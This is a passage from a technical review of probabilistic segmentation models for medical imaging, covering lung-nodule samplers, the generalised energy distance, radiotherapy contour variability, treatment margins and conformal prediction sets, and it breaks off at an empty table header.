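The first term of the loss penalises differences between the network's mask and the reader's. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior P(z | X), a Gaussian that another network computes from the image alone. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The two distributions need to be close because a new patient has no reader's mask, so the program has to draw z from the prior. Each draw gives one complete mask. The U-Net runs only once per image,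 so further samples take little extra computation.

The samples are coherent because every pixel receives the same z. In the earlier example of ten boundary segments that all depend on one unknown fact, z would represent that fact. The distribution over masks can have several modes even though the Gaussian on z has only one peak. For example, the last layers could turn every z whose first number is negative into an empty mask and every other z into a nodule, which gives two modes.

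PHiSeg, which Baumgartner and colleagues published in 2019, uses latent variables at several resolutions. The coarse ones can determine the overall shape, and the finer ones, which depend on them, can vary details of the edge.

### Drawing an outline out of noise

Diffusion models build the mask gradually. During training, a program blends a reader's mask y₀ with random noise ε to give y_t = a_t y₀ + σ_t ε. As the step t increases, a_t falls from 1 to 0 and σ_t rises from 0 to 1, until only noise remains. A network receives the scan, the noisy mask and the step, and learns to predict the noise. To draw a new mask, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it. Early on, the network's estimate of the mask is a blend of all plausible masks. As the noise falls, the partial mask comes to fit one of them better than the others, and the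 remaining steps sharpen it. Different starting noise can produce a different outline or no outline.

A model that handles each slice separately may draw a nodule on one slice and nothing on the next. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (Wu, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) instead samples the whole three-dimensional mask at once. An ordinary network first predicts a consensus mask ŷ. The diffusion model then learns only the residual y₀ − ŷ, the difference between an individual reader's mask and the consensus. Sampling starts from noise centred on ŷ, so the model does not have to locate the nodule again.

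Flow matching moves a sample along a path instead of removing noise from it. Each training step picks a random starting point x₀, a reader's mask x₁, and a point on the straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t, t and the scan. Since many lines can pass near the same point, it learns their average velocity there. To generate a mask, the program draws a starting point, which is the only random step in the basic method, and follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

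Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation*, start from a rough prediction instead of pure noise. They first train a network to fit a Gaussian to the logits, as stochastic segmentation networks do, and then freeze it. Next they train a flow to move samples from this Gaussian towards the radiologists' masks, so the flow can correct some of the Gaussian's errors. At each step of this training, they also extrapolate along the current velocity to t = 1 and penalise the resulting mask for poor overlap with the radiologists' masks.

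### The generalised energy distance

A single correct mask would not be enough to grade these samplers, because the readers supply several. The usual score is the generalised energy distance, or GED:

D²_GED = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)].

S and S′ are two independent samples from the model, Y and Y′ are two random picks from the readers' masks, and E is the average. The distance d between two masks is one minus their overlap, which is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The distance is 0 between two empty masks and 1 between an empty and a non-empty mask. The first term penalises samples that differ from the readers' masks. The other two terms subtract the spread among the samples and the spread among the readers' masks, so a model is not penalised for varying as much as the readers do. Lower scores are better.

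If two readers draw the same mask and two draw nothing, two random picks from the readers differ half the time, so the last term is 0.5.

| Model | 2E[d(S, Y)] | E[d(S, S′)] | E[d(Y, Y′)] | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws the readers' mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always draws nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Draws the readers' mask half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the time draws a mask with 70% overlap | 1.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

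In general, if a model draws the mask with probability p and a share q of the readers drew it, the score is 2(p − q)². The last row has a poor outline but the right chance of drawing one, and it scores far better than the first row, whose outline is perfect. Zepf and colleagues showed that on real scans, too, the score mostly reflects whether models draw a nodule as often as the readers do. They propose two extra scores, one that checks only whether each mask is empty and one that compares only the non-empty masks. On 1,980 test images, a different model came first on each of the three scores.

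Kohl and colleagues found that every model's score fell as they drew more samples. Part of such a fall can be an artefact. If the second term's average includes each sample paired with itself, that term is too small, and the perfect model in the third row scores about 0.03 with 16 samples and 0.005 with 100.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues compared their flow-matching model with earlier ones on two-dimensional slices. In *SARFA*, Ward and Imran (2026) did the same for their model, which adapts the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network. Their model produces 16 candidate masks, and its training favours those that enclose tissue similar in brightness and texture to the tissue inside the radiologist's mask. Both comparisons include P²SAM, an earlier adaptation of the Segment Anything Model. Li and colleagues also include CCDM, a 2023 diffusion model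 that works directly on label categories.

| Model | GED in Li and colleagues, 16 samples | GED in Li and colleagues, 100 samples | GED in Ward and Imran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net (2018) | 0.310 | 0.252 | 0.324 |
| PHiSeg (2019) | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.262 |
| CCDM (2023) | 0.212 | 0.183 | – |
| P²SAM (2024) | 0.208 | – | 0.353 |
| Flow matching, Li and colleagues (2025) | 0.206 | 0.162 | – |
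| *SARFA* (2026) | – | – | 0.206 |

The flow-matching model's score is about a third lower than the Probabilistic U-Net's with 100 samples, but with 16 it leads P²SAM by only 0.002. P²SAM's own scores in the two comparisons differ by more than the gap between the oldest and newest models in the 16-sample column, so ranking the two new models against each other from these tables would be unsafe.

Wu and colleagues scored whole volumes, which is a harder test. Their model had a GED of 0.208, compared with 0.547 for a three-dimensional Probabilistic U-Net. The Probabilistic U-Net also did worse than nnU-Net, a strong standard network that gives only one mask and scored 0.474. Wu and colleagues then matched each reader's mask with the best of 16 samples and measured the overlap by the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. Their model reached 0.80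 on whole volumes. CCDM, which works slice by slice, reached 0.75 when they scored slices separately but only 0.25 on whole volumes, so samples that look right on every slice can still misrepresent the nodule as a whole.

On one of the two other datasets, the best samples from Wu and colleagues' model matched individual readers less well than the Probabilistic U-Net's did (0.63 against 0.77), although Wu and colleagues' model had a lower GED. Their design also assumes that experts mostly agree on the object's rough location and differ mainly about its edge. For many marks in LIDC-IDRI, experts disagree about the rough location itself.

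### Whether there is a nodule at all

A radiologist deciding whether to call a patient back may care more about whether a nodule exists than about its exact edge. Ma (2026), in *Beyond Boundary Noise*, tested whether common uncertainty measures capture presence ambiguity, which is disagreement between readers about whether there is a nodule at all. The study evaluated four network architectures for three-dimensional segmentation on LIDC-IDRI and used a second collection, LNDb, as an external check. It estimated uncertainty with deep ensembles and with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and records how the prediction changes.

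The usual procedure is to compute the entropy at each voxel and then combine the values into one number for the case. Ma found that the entropy maps reflected noise at the boundary and small differences in how the radiologists drew the outlines. The maps carried too little information to separate nodules whose existence the radiologists disputed from those they agreed on.

Adding up entropy can mislead, partly because nodules differ in size. Take a disputed nodule 5 millimetres across, with a probability of 50% in every voxel, and one that everyone accepts, 20 millimetres across, with a probability of 50% only in a rim 1 millimetre thick. With voxels of one cubic millimetre, the disputed nodule has a total entropy of about 65 bits and the undisputed one about 1,260, nearly 20 times as much. *Better than Average* (2026) found that combining the values in ways that account for their position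 in the image works better in later tasks than plain averaging. But Ma traces the loss partly to the segmentation output itself, and no way of combining the map's values can recover information which that output has already discarded.

The information was still present earlier in the network. Ma froze the trained segmentation networks and trained a small network, called a head, to predict presence ambiguity from their internal features. The head did substantially better than every entropy-based measure on all four architectures and both collections. It also matched or beat the Probabilistic U-Net and another model trained explicitly on the readers' disagreement.

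The comparison with entropy is somewhat uneven, since the head learned from examples of disagreement and the entropy measures did not. The comparison with the Probabilistic U-Net is fairer, because that model also learns from several readers. *Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations* (2019) had already used disagreement between readers as a training target, and reported better uncertainty estimates on the same lung scans. Both approaches need scans that several people have read. The head produces no outline, so a hospital could use it to decide which cases need a second opinion and use a sampler to show where the edge of a nodule might lie.

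### Predicting readers or predicting tumours

All these models learn what radiologists draw. A perfect GED means that a model's masks vary as the radiologists' masks do, but those masks can still be wrong about where the tumour is. If half of all radiologists would mark a certain kind of spot, and follow-up later confirmed nine in ten such spots as nodules, a model that matched the radiologists would assign a probability of 50% when the chance of a nodule was 90%.

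Four radiologists are a small sample. If exactly half of all radiologists would mark a nodule, four independent readers would split evenly only 37.5% of the time. A model that predicted the true share and drew the right outline would still have an average GED of 0.125 on such nodules, because the four readers often don't match that share. Averaging over many nodules allows models to be compared despite this noise, but a score on one patient means little.

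Leaving out slices that no reader marked adds a bias to the usual training data. If a quarter of radiologists would mark a nodule, four independent readers will all leave it unmarked 32% of the time. In the remaining cases, an average of 37% of the readers mark it, so a model trained on those cases will overstate how often radiologists would mark such a nodule.

One reply is to use statistical methods that estimate the true label of each voxel from the readers' outlines, together with each reader's error rates. According to *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), this can work only if each reader does better than chance and there are at least three readers, since any disagreement between two fits equally well with either of them being wrong. Errors that readers share are a further problem. If a faint part of a tumour does not show up on the scan, all four radiologists may leave it out,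 and their agreement will look like certainty.

Other researchers accept the readers' opinions as the target. Grand Challenge's *TwinTrack*, an algorithm for outlining pancreatic tumours, adjusts its probabilities to match the mean human response, treating disagreement between experts as real uncertainty. A probability of 70% then means that about 70% of experts would mark that voxel. This is useful for deciding whether to ask a colleague, but a surgeon choosing how much tissue to remove needs the probability of disease, and the experts' opinions are only indirect evidence of that.

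Recording readers' judgements in more detail would help with part of the problem. A single contour cannot show how sure the reader was, so Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked annotators for two, one around what they were confident about and one around everything that might belong to the object. Repeated readings can also separate a reader's own inconsistency from real disagreement between readers. For *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung-screening dataset from Québec, a radiologist reread 51 scans after at least four months, and a first-year resident also read them. LIDC-IDRI does not allow this comparison because its readers are anonymous. Neither method can reveal an error that every reader makes, so researchers also need evidence from outside the scan, such as tissue samples or the patient's later history.

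## Contours for radiotherapy: a Gaussian on the logits and what replaced it

Doctors who plan radiotherapy face a harder version of the radiologists' problem, because part of the region they must outline does not show up on any scan. They draw one contour around the visible tumour and another, the clinical target volume, around all the tissue that may contain cancer cells. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* that doctors infer this second contour from the tumour's biology, the routes by which lymph drains from it, and facts about the patient such as earlier operations.

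### Why the contour matters

The contours determine where the dose goes. If they are too small, cancer cells may survive, and if they are too large, healthy organs receive radiation for no benefit. Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026) write in *From Vision to Context* that disagreement between doctors about the target causes more geometric error than patient positioning or organ movement. *The clinical target distribution* puts the uncertainty in the clinical target volume at a centimetre or more, compared with millimetres for dose delivery. In *Variability in target delineation of cervical carcinoma*, eight physicians outlined the target for the same patient, and their volumes ranged from 0.51 to 1.41 times the median.

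Poor contours are associated with worse outcomes, but the evidence is indirect. *Inter-clinician delineation variation for a new highly-conformal flank target volume* cites a large trial in advanced head and neck cancer. After two years, the cancer was controlled in and around its original site in 54% of patients whose radiotherapy had departed seriously from the protocol, compared with 78% of the others. Inexperience may explain part of that gap, since treatment quality rose with the number of patients a centre enrolled.

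Zhong, Men and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Clinical Trial Quality Assurance on Outcome*, studied 767 patients from another head and neck trial. Reviewers' scores for the target contours were associated with local control of the tumour but not with survival. The reviewers judged the contours unacceptable in only 46 patients, too few for a reliable comparison. *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the TROG 12.01 randomised trial* examined nine patients whose cancer had come back in or near the treated area. In four of them, reviewers found serious protocol violations that could well have contributed to the recurrence, and at least two of these concerned the outline of affected lymph nodes.

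Planners rarely quantify this uncertainty. Vásquez Osorio, Shortall and colleagues (2022) want to change that with probabilistic planning, which accounts for the range of possible contours when choosing the dose. As a first step, *Contour Generation with Realistic Inter-observer Variation* presents an algorithm for generating many realistic contours that vary as experts' contours do.

### A Gaussian on the logits

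*Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, by Miguel Monteiro and colleagues at Imperial College London, introduced a simple sampler of this kind in 2020. It puts a multivariate Gaussian on the logits, the raw scores for each label at each voxel, and draws a mask in three steps.

1. A network reads the scan once. For each voxel and label, it outputs a mean logit, a variance for independent noise, and R further numbers. Over the whole scan, these form a list of means μ, a diagonal matrix D and a matrix P with R columns.
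2. The program draws R standard normal numbers z, which the whole scan shares, and a separate standard normal number for each voxel and label, which together form the list ε. It computes the logits η = μ + Pz + D^(1/2) ε, whose covariance is D + PPᵀ.
3. At each voxel, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the program picks the most probable label.

Each column of P is a pattern of change across the whole scan, and the matching number in z sets its strength and direction. With R = 10, the network outputs 12 numbers per voxel and label. For a scan of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels, that is 85 million numbers per label, compared with 2.5 × 10¹³ distinct entries in a full covariance matrix. Drawing more samples takes little compute because the network does not have to run again. Gogoi and colleagues later used the same form of covariance for lane lines.

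For training, the program draws M sets of logits (20 for the lung scans) and minimises

−log [ (1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ],

where yᵢ is the expert's label at voxel i. The product over voxels is the probability of the expert's entire mask under one sample. Since the average comes after the product, one sample that is right everywhere counts for far more than many samples that are each right in half the voxels. Training therefore rewards samples whose errors go together in the right way.

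As with the Probabilistic U-Net, the masks can have several modes even though they are generated from Gaussian random numbers. For example, the difference between the tumour and healthy-tissue logits may have a mean of zero throughout a doubtful region, with one column of P raising or lowering it across the whole region at once. Half of the samples then label nearly the whole region as tumour, and the other half label almost none of it.

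Monteiro and colleagues tested this on a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely masks. The first seven pixels were always on, the last seven were always off, and the middle seven were either all on or all off. A perfect model would give each mask a probability of 50%. Their model with R = 2 reached about 39%, while a model with independent errors gave each mask less than 1%, as expected from seven coin tosses (1/128). Training was delicate even on this small problem because the ideal solution has an infinite covariance in the middle of the line. They had to train the means first and stop before the numbers overflowed.

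On the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, the model with R = 10 had a generalised energy distance (GED, the score from the previous section, where lower is better) of 0.225. This was level with PHiSeg and better than the Probabilistic U-Net. With independent errors, the GED was 0.622 because the model drew almost the same mask every time.

They also applied the method to three-dimensional scans of brain tumours, each labelled by one radiologist. The method's mean prediction was about as accurate as an ordinary network's, and on average 26% of its samples matched the radiologist's labels better than the mean prediction did. Whole structures appeared in some samples but not in others. Where the edge of a lesion was uncertain, the entire border moved in or out from one sample to the next. Six years later, the same behaviour proved a problem for radiotherapy.

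### Rank and effective rank

Another team at Imperial College London set out the method's weaknesses in *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrates on the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the values can vary. The shared part of the covariance, PPᵀ, has a rank of at most R, typically 10, even with millions of voxels. D raises the rank of the full matrix, but only by adding independent noise, so the analysis concerns the shared part.

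Their first result is that, for d pixels and k labels, the covariance of the label probabilities has a higher rank than the covariance of the logits whenever the latter has a rank r below d(k − 1). This happens because the softmax bends straight lines into curves. If one shared number z moves the logits of two pixels, the pair of logits moves along a straight line, so its covariance has rank 1. The pair of probabilities generally moves along a curve in the plane, so its covariance has rank 2.

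The extra directions may hardly matter, however, if the curve is almost straight. The effective rank accounts for this by weighting each direction by its share of the total variation. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix (for a covariance matrix, the variances along its independent directions) and pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Ten equal variances give an effective rank of 10. If each variance is half the previous one, two directions give an effective rank of 1.9, five give 3.5 and ten give 3.97. Adding more directions never raises it above 4.

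According to the main theorem, the effective rank of the label probabilities grows more slowly than in proportion to r, which would mean that a larger P brings diminishing returns. The published proof supports only the weaker claim that the singular values are almost never all equal, which implies that the effective rank is lower than the rank. But the effective rank could be lower than the rank and still grow in proportion to it. For example, if half the singular values were twice as large as the other half, the effective rank would be 94% of the rank at any size.

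The Gaussian model also had practical problems in experiments. When De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues raised the assumed rank even mildly on the lung scans, the model tended to collapse and produce nearly the same mask every time. They also built artificial images in which each quadrant held a square, a plus sign, a dot or nothing, according to fixed probabilities. The true covariance had rank 12, and a Gaussian model with rank 2 produced shapes that did not exist. Their new model did better than even a full-rank Gaussian, so raising the rank alone would not have been enough to match it.

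### A learned start and a small flow

The new model, Flow-SSN, uses two networks. A large one, with 14 million parameters for the lung scans, processes the image once and outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel's logits. These define the starting distribution, a Gaussian with independent errors. A small network with 150,000 parameters then uses flow matching to move each random draw from this Gaussian towards a complete mask. It processes all the pixels together, so it can make their errors depend on each other without a covariance matrix of any assumed rank.

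Unlike the flow of Li and colleagues, which also starts from a learned Gaussian, Flow-SSN can train both networks together. Most samplers of this type start from pure noise and run a large network at every step. With a learned start, only the small network has to run repeatedly. This cut the time per image to a fifth of what a version starting from fixed noise needed, without worsening the score. With 250 steps, Flow-SSN needed about a ninth of the computation of CCDM, the diffusion model from 2023.

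| Model on the lung scans | GED, 16 samples | GED, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the logits, improved version | 0.241 | 0.212 |
| Flow-SSN, one step | 0.240 | 0.212 |
| Flow-SSN, 250 steps | 0.207 | 0.181 |

The one-step version processes the image in small strips, and each strip can depend on those before it. This also removes the low-rank limit, but the one-step version scored no better than the improved Gaussian. On these scans, removing the limit was not enough, and the gain came with the many-step flow. But on photographs of the eye in which seven ophthalmologists had outlined the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve, both versions of Flow-SSN scored 0.089 with 100 samples, and the one-step version was about 200 times faster.

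### The radiotherapy test

In *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation* (September 2026), Todd, Kim and colleagues from Imperial College London and the Royal Marsden Hospital tested these models on clinical target volumes, using CT scans from 55 cases. They relied on clinician-defined ranges instead of asking several experts to outline every case.

The idea comes from *New target volume delineation and PTV strategies to further personalise radiotherapy* (Bernstein, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). One experienced clinician draws an inner contour around everything that certainly belongs to the target and an outer contour around everything that might. The gap between them can be wide on one side of the target and narrow on another. This takes far less work than ten separate readings, but it assumes the clinician can judge the limits of their own knowledge.

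Flow-SSN performed poorly at first on volumes of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels. Todd and colleagues fixed this by training the network on noisier inputs. They replaced t, the mask's share in the blend of starting noise and mask, with t/(3 − 2t), so that halfway along the path the mask makes up 25% of the blend instead of 50%. In a large volume, many neighbouring voxels carry the same information about the shape, so a network can detect it through moderate noise. Heavier noise trains the network to determine the overall shape itself.

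They also built a faster model, L2L-Flow. One network compresses masks to 48 × 48 × 48 positions, a 64th of the original number, and expands them again. Another takes the scan as input and supplies a starting distribution in the compressed space, where the flow takes eight steps. Speed matters because some hospitals adapt the plan to the patient's anatomy during the course of treatment.

With so few cases, they used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other four. The Dice score measures overlap with the reference contours, and higher is better.

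| Model | GED | Dice | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoSE, a mixture of several experts' styles | 0.183 | 0.893 | 0.82 |
| PHiSeg | 0.177 | 0.898 | 4.90 |
| Gaussian on the logits | 0.167 | 0.896 | 0.62 |
| Flow-SSN, original noise | 0.165 | 0.894 | 15.30 |
| Flow-SSN, changed noise | 0.155 | 0.899 | 13.47 |
| L2L-Flow | 0.161 | 0.896 | 0.94 |

Given these results, a hospital might well choose the Gaussian. It is the fastest model, and its GED is only 0.006 worse than L2L-Flow's, a gap similar in size to the uncertainties in the scores (0.004 to 0.008).

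After looking at the contours, however, Todd and colleagues judged the Gaussian model's unsuitable for planning because they looked so unlike human disagreement. For one case, they had outlines from ten clinical experts, which crossed each other many times. One expert might include more tissue on the left and less on the right, while another did the opposite. The samples from the flow models crossed in a similar way. The Gaussian model's contours were concentric and differed only in how far the whole outline had grown or shrunk.

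A low effective rank could produce this pattern. The contour lies where the logits for tumour and healthy tissue are equal. If one column of P dominates and has the same sign all round the edge, changing its strength moves the whole contour outwards or inwards. Contours cross only when the logits rise on one side and fall on another. However, Todd and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of their samples, and the training data could also explain the pattern. An inner contour lies inside an outer one by definition, so training on such pairs gives the model examples of growth and shrinkage but none of crossing.

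### Why the energy distance missed it

The GED compares whole masks, so it might seem well suited to catching such a fault. But when masks differ only near the edge, it depends almost entirely on the marginal probabilities. If the volume that two masks cover between them is always close to some value A, measured in voxels, the score is approximately

GED ≈ (2/A) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the share of the model's samples that include voxel i and qᵢ is the share of the experts' masks that do. How the voxels go together has dropped out of the formula.

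Suppose a target has a core of 90 cubic centimetres that is certain to belong to it and a doubtful strip of 10 cubic centimetres on each side. Experts include each strip half the time, independently of the other. A concentric model includes both strips or neither.

| Source of the contours | Both strips | Exactly one strip | Neither strip | GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, or a perfect model | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
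| Concentric model | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Model that always draws the core and the left strip | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.093 |

The concentric model scores almost perfectly, although it doubles the chance that the target includes both strips and never produces the most common kind of expert contour. If the left strip touched the bladder and the right strip the bowel, a planner who relied on this model would never consider a target that extends towards only one of them. In the radiotherapy study, a penalty of 0.002 would be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The scores in the main comparison also measure agreement with the clinicians' nested ranges, so a model gains even less by drawing contours that cross.

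A related experiment by an overlapping team has the same limitation. Kim, Todd and colleagues (2026) trained a stochastic segmentation model on inner, standard and outer contours of the lymph node region in 55 cases of cervical cancer. They compared how far the sampled contours and the experts' contours varied in each of eight directions. Both varied most in largely the same directions, with rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.98 in five nodal regions, they report in the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology's (ESTRO) *Abstract Book PART II*. The sampled contours varied less than the experts', by a median of 1 millimetre. But a concentric model can have the right amount of variation in every direction. To detect this problem, the researchers would have to compare how often opposite sides of the contour move outwards together in the model's samples and in the experts' contours.

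### How far the evidence reaches

The concentric finding rests on a visual judgement of one case. The 55 scans are private, so other groups cannot repeat the comparison. Todd and colleagues also tested the models on a public collection of 90 scans, in which three raters had outlined the pancreas, kidneys and liver. Flow-SSN with the changed noise again scored best, and the Gaussian model produced false correlations between organs. L2L-Flow lost fine details of the pancreas until the researchers compressed the masks less. It was then still about five times as fast as Flow-SSN. These organs are visible on a scan, so the test is weak evidence for how the models perform on targets that doctors have to infer.

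The models in the radiotherapy study also use only the scan, while doctors know the patient's history. Kombat and colleagues describe LLMSeg, a model that outlines the target for breast cancer from the scan together with the stage of the cancer, the type of surgery and the side of the body. On patients from two outside groups, its Dice scores were 0.82 and 0.84. A model that used only the images scored 0.73 and 0.44 on those groups, down from 0.81 on its own hospital's patients. A sampler without the medical record may therefore treat variation as random when a doctor could resolve it by reading the record. Buchner and colleagues report that experts also differ substantially less when they follow guidelines.

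It is also unclear how doctors would use the samples. Maruccio, Simões and Cnossen (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, gave clinicians maps of a model's uncertainty to use while correcting its contours. The clinicians did not trust the maps much, and they spent about as much time and made about as many changes with them as without them. The contours were already good, so the maps may have had little to add. Planning software could use whole sampled contours directly, as Vásquez Osorio and colleagues intend, so that doctors would not have to interpret them. Todd and colleagues did not calculate treatment plans from their samples, so their study does not show how much the choice between concentric and crossing contours would change the dose.

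## Margins, dose and volume: sets that promise to contain the tumour

Radiotherapy planners usually allow for uncertainty by adding a margin around the clinical target volume and planning the full dose for the enlarged region, rather than by sampling contours. This region works like a prediction set, since it should contain the target wherever the target turns out to be. The margin's width traditionally comes from a formula based on Gaussian errors. Newer methods derive the width from a model's past errors, and researchers have begun to build similar sets for the dose at each voxel.

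### A margin in millimetres

In 2000, Marcel van Herk and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute derived the best-known formula for the width:

M = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ.

Here Σ is a single number, the standard deviation of systematic errors, such as a contour drawn too far to the left, which stay the same throughout a patient's treatment. σ is the standard deviation of random errors, such as small differences in how the patient lies on the table, which change from session to session. The goal is for 90% of patients to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose everywhere in the target. If Σ and σ are both 3 mm, the margin is 7.5 + 2.1 = 9.6 mm. For a spherical target 5 cm across, the treated volume is then 2.65 times the target's volume.

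Both coefficients rest on Gaussian assumptions. If a systematic error shifts the target in three dimensions, with a standard deviation of Σ along each axis, the shift is shorter than 2.5Σ in 90% of patients. Random errors largely average out over many sessions and mainly blur the edge of the dose. The 0.7σ term approximates the extra width needed to compensate for this blurring with a typical beam.

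Treating every systematic error as a shift is a strong assumption, because a shift moves one side of the target outwards and the opposite side inwards. Suppose the error at each point of the surface has a standard deviation of 3 mm. If the target can only grow or shrink as a whole, a margin of 3.8 mm contains it in 90% of patients. The margin needed rises to 7.5 mm for a shift, and to 9.2 mm if 100 patches of the surface err independently. The right margin therefore depends on how errors at different points are correlated, which the standard deviation at each point does not describe.

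A margin can also vary with direction. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) compares a directional band with the uniform margin used in proton therapy for head and neck cancer, which is at least 3 mm with daily imaging. Margins of the same width add very different volumes in different patients, so the paper compares the two at equal volume. The comparison covers only changes in anatomy between sessions, and the paper makes no recommendation about clinical margins.

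Doctors differ in what they want a margin to guarantee. *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making* (2026) reports interviews with eight radiation oncologists at three centres. Of the five who treat brain or head and neck cancers, three wanted more than one probabilistic goal for the target and two were unsure.

### A target made of probabilities

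Disagreement about the contour can make margins very large. If it adds a systematic error of 5 mm to the 3 mm above, the combined Σ is √(3² + 5²) = 5.8 mm and the margin grows to 16.7 mm. *The clinical target distribution* avoids a hard edge by giving each voxel a probability pᵢ of containing tumour, which it calculates from nested shells a physician draws.

Planning software normally adds up a penalty f(dᵢ) over the voxels of the target, where dᵢ is the dose at voxel i. The penalty grows with the square of any shortfall from the prescribed dose. The proposal weights each term by the probability of tumour:

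F = Σᵢ pᵢ f(dᵢ).

Conventional planning is the special case where pᵢ is 1 inside the target and 0 outside.

The weighted sum is the expected penalty, so it depends only on the marginal probabilities. Dependence between voxels matters earlier, when the software converts the shells into those probabilities. Assuming that voxels are independent favours the inner layers over the outer edge. In one test case with four layers around a cylinder, the chance that disease extended past a layer's inner surface was 80% for the innermost layer, then 60%, 40% and 20%. Treating voxels as independent gave those in the innermost layer nearly 12 times the weight of those in the outermost. The ratio is only 4 if the disease instead fills all the space out to one of the shells.

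In this test case, the probabilistic plan covered the innermost and outermost layers better than a conventional plan with the same average dose to a neighbouring organ, but it gave more dose to the part of that organ right beside the target. In a second artificial case, the planners kept the same contours but lowered the limit on the average whole-body dose from 10 to 5 and then to 2.95 gray (Gy). The fully treated region shrank from the outermost shell to the middle one and then to the innermost.

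*Implications of Clinical Target Distribution Weighted Radiotherapy Optimization* (2022) later tested the method on artificial cases. The method gave slightly worse trade-offs than conventional plans with adjustable margins when the lowest dose in the target mattered most, but it was better at keeping the dose high towards the centre of the target when sparing a nearby organ was critical. Minimising an average penalty can leave an unlikely part of the target with too little dose, and it sets no limit on how often this happens.

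### Margins sized from past errors

Conformal prediction can set the width of a margin without assuming a Gaussian distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) starts from a network's predicted mask and widens it by dilation, which adds the pixels next to the mask's edge.

1. For each calibration image, count how many dilations the predicted mask needs before it covers a chosen share of the true mask, such as 99%.
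2. Take the conformal quantile of these counts, as in the basic procedure.
3. Dilate every new mask that many times.

For a quantile of 90%, the widened mask covers at least 99% of the object in at least 90% of images. The method needs only the finished masks, so a hospital could apply it to commercial software that does not output its internal scores.

Mossina and Friedrich tested the method on images of polyps, growths in the bowel. They compared it with lowering the probability at which the network marks a pixel as polyp. The last two columns give the average area of the final mask relative to that of the original prediction.

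| Share of images with the promised coverage | Share of the polyp to cover | Area after dilation | Area after lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.78 | 8.95 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.03 | 15.0 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| 95% | 99% | 4.14 | 15.2 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.84 | 16.1 |

Covering 99.9% of the polyp in 95% of images instead of 90% raises the average number of dilations from 23 to 69. Under van Herk's Gaussian assumptions, the same change would widen the systematic part of the margin by only 12%. The network outlines most polyps well but misses a few badly, so its errors have a much heavier tail than a Gaussian.

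Lowering the threshold on this network's scores works poorly for strict coverage. Davenport (2024), in *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation*, found that the scores typically drop just outside a polyp and then rise again further away, so a threshold low enough to include the whole polyp can also include distant healthy tissue.

Davenport builds two sets for each image. The inner set should contain only polyp, and the outer set should contain all of it. For the inner set, the method finds the highest score of any healthy pixel in each calibration image and takes the 90% conformal quantile of these maxima. In a new image, it keeps only pixels that score above this value. For the outer set, it measures how far the true polyp extends beyond the predicted outline in each calibration image. It then expands the predicted outline of a new image in every direction by the 90%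 quantile of these distances.

Each set is right with a probability of at least 90%, but both together may be right less often. To get 90% for both, Davenport allowed a 2% error rate for the inner set and 8% for the outer one, because it is harder to identify where a polyp ends than where its middle is. Across 1,000 random divisions of 1,500 images, average coverage was at or above the target. When an outer set has no inner set inside it, the doctor can see that there may be no polyp.

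If a network misses a second tumour far from the first, dilating the predicted mask reaches it only by marking everything in between. A set that contains the object may also be a poor outline of it. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) found that, in images of farm fields, dilated masks often overlapped poorly with the true field. Its method produces several masks, at least one of which should overlap well.

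### Covering the whole tumour or missing little on average

The sets in the previous section limit how often a mask falls short. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average size of a loss instead. For tumours, the loss can be the share of true tumour pixels that the mask misses. The program lowers the threshold on the pixel probabilities until

(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

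where R is the average missed share on n calibration images and α is the permitted average. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the mask misses the new patient's whole tumour. For α = 10%, R may be at most 9.9% with 1,000 images and 8.2% with 50. In a test on polyps with 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random divisions of the data.

An average of 10% can describe very different results, as three imaginary groups of 100 patients show.

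| Errors in 100 patients | Average share of tumour missed | Patients whose whole tumour is covered |
|---|---|---|
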